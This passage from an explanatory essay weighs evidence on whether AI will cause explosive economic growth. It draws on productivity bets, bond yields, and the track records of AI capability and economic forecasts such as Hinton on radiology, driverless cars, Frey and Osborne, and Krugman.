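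If Brynjolfsson wins, that would be evidence against Gordon's pessimism, but it wouldn't show that AI had transformed the economy. Growth of 2.2% a year is the American average since 1947. McAfee reports that Daniel Rock, who developed the productivity J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, thinks generative AI is still too new to appear in the national figures and attributes the growth to the machine learning of the 2010s instead. The bet began just before the pandemic, during which productivity rose and fell sharply. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks these swings were probably mostly a measurement problem. They largely cancelled out, so they should have little effect on a ten-year average.

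Productivity figures are revised so much that it is risky to read much into a single year. Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025 and said the economy was entering a "harvest phase", according to Fortune (2026). The official figure was 2.1% when ColoradoBiz reported it a few weeks later, and is now 2.3%. The estimate for 2024 was revised up, from the 2.7% that Marketplace (2025) reported to 3.2%. These revisions are as large as the entire annual contribution many economists expect from AI.

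### What interest rates imply

Lenders and borrowers make a much larger implicit bet about growth. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, while companies that expect a boom want money to invest. Both should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. In a standard model where an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by one percentage point.

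Real interest rates do not suggest that investors are confident of explosive growth. In late 2025, the US government could borrow for 30 years at about 2.5% above inflation. In the standard model, if investors were certain that growth would stay at 2% for ten years and then rise to 10% for the next 20, the 30-year real rate would be about five percentage points higher than with 2% growth throughout.

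A smaller chance of fast growth would be much harder to detect from the rate. If investors gave the same boom a 20% chance, the 30-year rate would rise by only about 0.6 points. A loan that pays out in 30 years is worth most to its owner if the boom never comes, so investors price it mainly for that case. Government borrowing, central banks and pension funds can easily move real rates by that much. Bond prices are therefore strong evidence that investors don't regard a boom as nearly certain, but they don't show whether investors agree with Moll or with MacAskill.

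In their 2025 paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks, but they would be expected to rise if each release had made investors more confident of a boom. The fall could also mean that investors saw less danger of an AI catastrophe, since people who fear one have less reason to save. With so few releases, other economic news could also have affected the result.

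Investors could be wrong in any case. Bond traders have no obvious advantage in judging how soon robots will be able to care for dementia patients, and anyone who bet heavily on a boom in the 2040s might wait many years for the bet to pay off.

### The record on what AI can do

Past predictions give some idea of whom to trust, provided that we grade forecasts of AI's abilities separately from forecasts of its effects.

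Early researchers were much too optimistic about AI's abilities. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work that a person could do. In 1985 they could barely recognise everyday objects. In 1966 Simon also argued that the world's economic problems for the next generation would come from scarcity, and that fears of too much abundance were misplaced. This economic forecast was right, partly because the machines he had predicted never arrived.

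Recently, forecasters have more often underestimated AI's progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of difficult problems from school math competitions. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it checked the results of its 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the tournament's experts had given it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

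These forecasters wrote down probabilities in advance and other people checked them, which makes this better evidence than a collection of famous remarks. But the measures covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so they provide little evidence about whether forecasters also underestimate progress in robotics or in work whose quality is hard to judge.

Some optimistic forecasts have been reasonably accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and building superhuman systems by the end of 2027. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it judged that most of the descriptive ones were on schedule, but that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted. For example, in the scenario AI solves 85% of the problems on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but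 the best published score that summer was about 75%.

At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places in October 2027 would happen in early 2029. That is a small error for such an unusual forecast, although the forecasters graded their own work. The scenario's economic boom comes in 2028 and later, so nobody can grade that part yet.

### The record on what AI does to the economy

People have repeatedly expected new technical abilities to change jobs and output much sooner than they did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Hundreds of approved AI tools can now help read scans. But American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000,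 about 48% more than in 2015, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress.

Mousa reports an estimate that radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that instantly, the same radiologists could handle about 56% more patients, because they would still have to talk to patients and colleagues and supervise scans. Cheaper or faster scans might also lead doctors to order more of them. Hinton later said he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was right that computers would become good at that part of the job, but he said too little about the rest of it.

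Predictions about driverless cars were too early, both for when the technology would work and for when it would be widely used. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in the company's cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. Early in 2026, it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, fewer than one in 10,000 of the trips Americans make.

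This case fits the sceptics' argument well, because the technology arrived three years late and then took much longer than that to spread. It also shows that an early failure can mislead, since anyone who concluded in 2019 that driverless taxis would never work was proved wrong within about a year.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation is harder to grade, because they were estimating what would become technically possible and did not predict how many jobs would be lost. Many readers still took the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment. Frey, Osborne and other researchers judged whether computers could do 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

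Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate has so far failed as a forecast of job losses. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable, yet the number of American accountants rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to nearly 1.6 million in 2024. The same 47% may yet look too low as an estimate of what computers could do, which is a good reason to be careful when someone turns a list of AI's abilities into a prediction about employment.

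Sceptics have also been wrong. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. He also thought the internet's growth would slow because most people have nothing to say to each other. He was badly wrong about how people would use it and which companies it would create, but less wrong about national growth. The productivity boom then under way ended in the mid-2000s, just as the internet became part of everyday life.

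Professional forecasters also missed that boom. In January 1997, the US Congressional Budget Office forecast growth of a little over 2% a year. The economy grew by more than 4% every year from 1997 to 2000. Forecasts close to the recent average are usually right, but they almost always miss changes in growth.

Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known AI optimists, by contrast forecast too much growth. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes his claim from the early 2000s that the economy could reach a growth rate above 3.5% within a year and safely sustain it. Growth averaged about 2.2% a year from 2001 to 2024. Kurzweil also predicted in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. Most experts then thought that date far too early, but it now looks much more reasonable. His growth forecast failed even though computing power, the basis of both predictions, kept rising quickly.

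### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Hinton, Musk and Krugman are on this list because they were famous and wrong. Suppose half of 100 expert forecasts came true. If people remember 20 of the 50 failures but only five of the 50 successes, four-fifths of the forecasts they remember will be failures. Hardly anyone now quotes the many predictions from the 1990s that the web would put travel agents out of work, though the number of American travel agents roughly halved between 2000 and 2015.

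Sceptics cite failed predictions by Simon and Musk, while optimists cite those by Krugman and by people who said that AI would never write a decent essay. A fairer approach is to collect forecasts without knowing how they turned out. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala attempted this in 2012 with 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the year in which the forecaster was writing, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

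This is some reason to distrust confident dates, but the sample ends before modern AI, and most of its forecasters gave a single date without a probability. The 2022 tournament and Karger's survey avoid both problems. Once the 2030 outcomes are known, researchers can compare them with the forecasts in Karger's survey to see which group (economists, AI experts or superforecasters) was closest about AI and which was closest about growth.

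### What a good record on AI is worth

A forecast of explosive growth combines predictions about what AI will be able to do and how the economy will respond. A good record of predicting AI's abilities is evidence only for the first part. Suppose a forecaster with such a record persuaded the economists that rapid progress by 2030 is 60% likely, up from their current 14%. If the economists kept their other views, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5% to about 3%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 3.5%.

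The record still matters for the second part where sceptics rely on a claim about what machines can do. If sceptics argue that growth will stay low because machines won't be able to rewire an old house, someone who has often been right about machines' abilities is worth listening to. That person has no special authority on how long a city will take to approve new housing or how families will spend the money they save on software. The most successful forecasts have also been about mental work that a computer can check, whereas explosive growth probably requires machines that can do most physical work too.

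The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap in its 2022 tournament. Views on the dangers of AI this century did not clearly differ between participants who did well on questions about the next few years and those who did badly. Short-term accuracy was therefore little help in choosing between the long-term forecasts.

The sceptics' good record on growth is less impressive than it seems, for a similar reason. Anyone who predicted every year since 1870 that the American economy would grow by less than 30% would have been right every time. Nearly all of today's optimists would have made the same predictions, because someone who expects explosive growth in 2035 still expects fairly ordinary growth in 2026. Ordinary growth this year is therefore little evidence for either side. The same growth in 2033 would be strong evidence for the sceptics if cheap robots were already working in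 most homes and factories.
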